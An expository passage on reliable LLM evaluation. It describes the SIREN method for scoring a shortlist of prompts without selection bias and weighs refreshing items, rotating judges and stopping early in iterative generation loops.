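At the end of a search, a developer often has several good prompts and wants to report one number. Choosing the best prompt and scoring it on the same items overstates the result, as in any selection. SIREN, from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separates the two steps:

1. The developer ends the search and freezes a shortlist of prompts.
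2. The developer takes a pool of items that the search never used and splits it at random into two halves.
3. Scores on one half determine how much weight each prompt gets.
4. Scores on the other half, averaged with those weights, give the result.
5. The developer repeats the split ten times and averages the results.

SIREN also calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the choice and the final score. The proof assumes a fixed shortlist and weights that change smoothly with the scores, and it takes the completed search as given. The interval therefore doesn't show how much the result would vary if the developer ran the search again.

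In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the best score overstated true performance by 4.3 points, and the nominal 95% interval around that score contained true performance only 49% of the time. The corresponding SIREN interval contained it about 94% of the time.

The results on real prompts are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ran prompt searches for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. Best-score reporting averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. But that reference value was the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture of prompts. When they compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average error was 0.22 points for best-score reporting and 0.24 for SIREN.

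Most of the apparent inflation therefore came from measuring different things. With the settings in these experiments, a prompt that scores 0.40 gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 0.30, so SIREN's result is close to the average of the shortlist. A developer who will deploy only the best prompt needs an estimate for that prompt. The developer could choose the prompt on one part of the pool and audit it on a separate 738 items, or score ten frozen prompts on the same 1,199 items, which bounds the error for all ten, including the winner.

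Neither SIREN nor these alternatives correct a judge's errors. The main experiments used questions with answer keys, but if a language model judged the answers instead, the reported score would include its errors.

### Refreshing items, rotating judges and stopping early

| Measure | Cost | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing items | 1,199 new items per round for ten rounds at the precision above | All judge error, including faults in the rubric |
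| Rotating judges | Checking each judge against human marks, and rescoring old versions when the judge changes | Errors that the judges share, faults in a common rubric, and the sampling gap if the items stay the same |
| Stopping early | Improvements that later rounds would have made | Any error that built up before the stop |

Refreshing items is the only one of these measures that has a guarantee, but it covers only the sampling gap. It is worth doing for a loop that revises code against a handful of test cases, but it doesn't help a loop that rewrites one essay.

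Rotating judges makes it harder for the generator to exploit one judge's peculiarities. Over many rounds, however, the generator adapts to the average of the judges, much as training on random halves of a rubric still adapts a model to the whole rubric. Rotation also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score in round 6 may come from a more lenient judge. Rescoring the previous version with the new judge fixes this but nearly doubles the number of verdicts in those rounds. A developer with three suitable judges may do better to use two for feedback and keep the third for audits, since every judge in the rotation already influences the generator.

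Stopping early limits both kinds of error, but the feedback judge's scores aren't a reliable guide to when to stop, because they often keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Stopping at the first failed audit works better and needs only 1,199 items for up to ten audits, because each audit takes place only if all the earlier ones were passed. This rule can still end a run during a temporary dip. A developer with enough computing power can instead finish all ten rounds, score the saved versions on the same 1,199 items and keep the one that scores highest. With 95% confidence, its true score is within 0.10 of the best saved version's, even if quality peaked in round 3.
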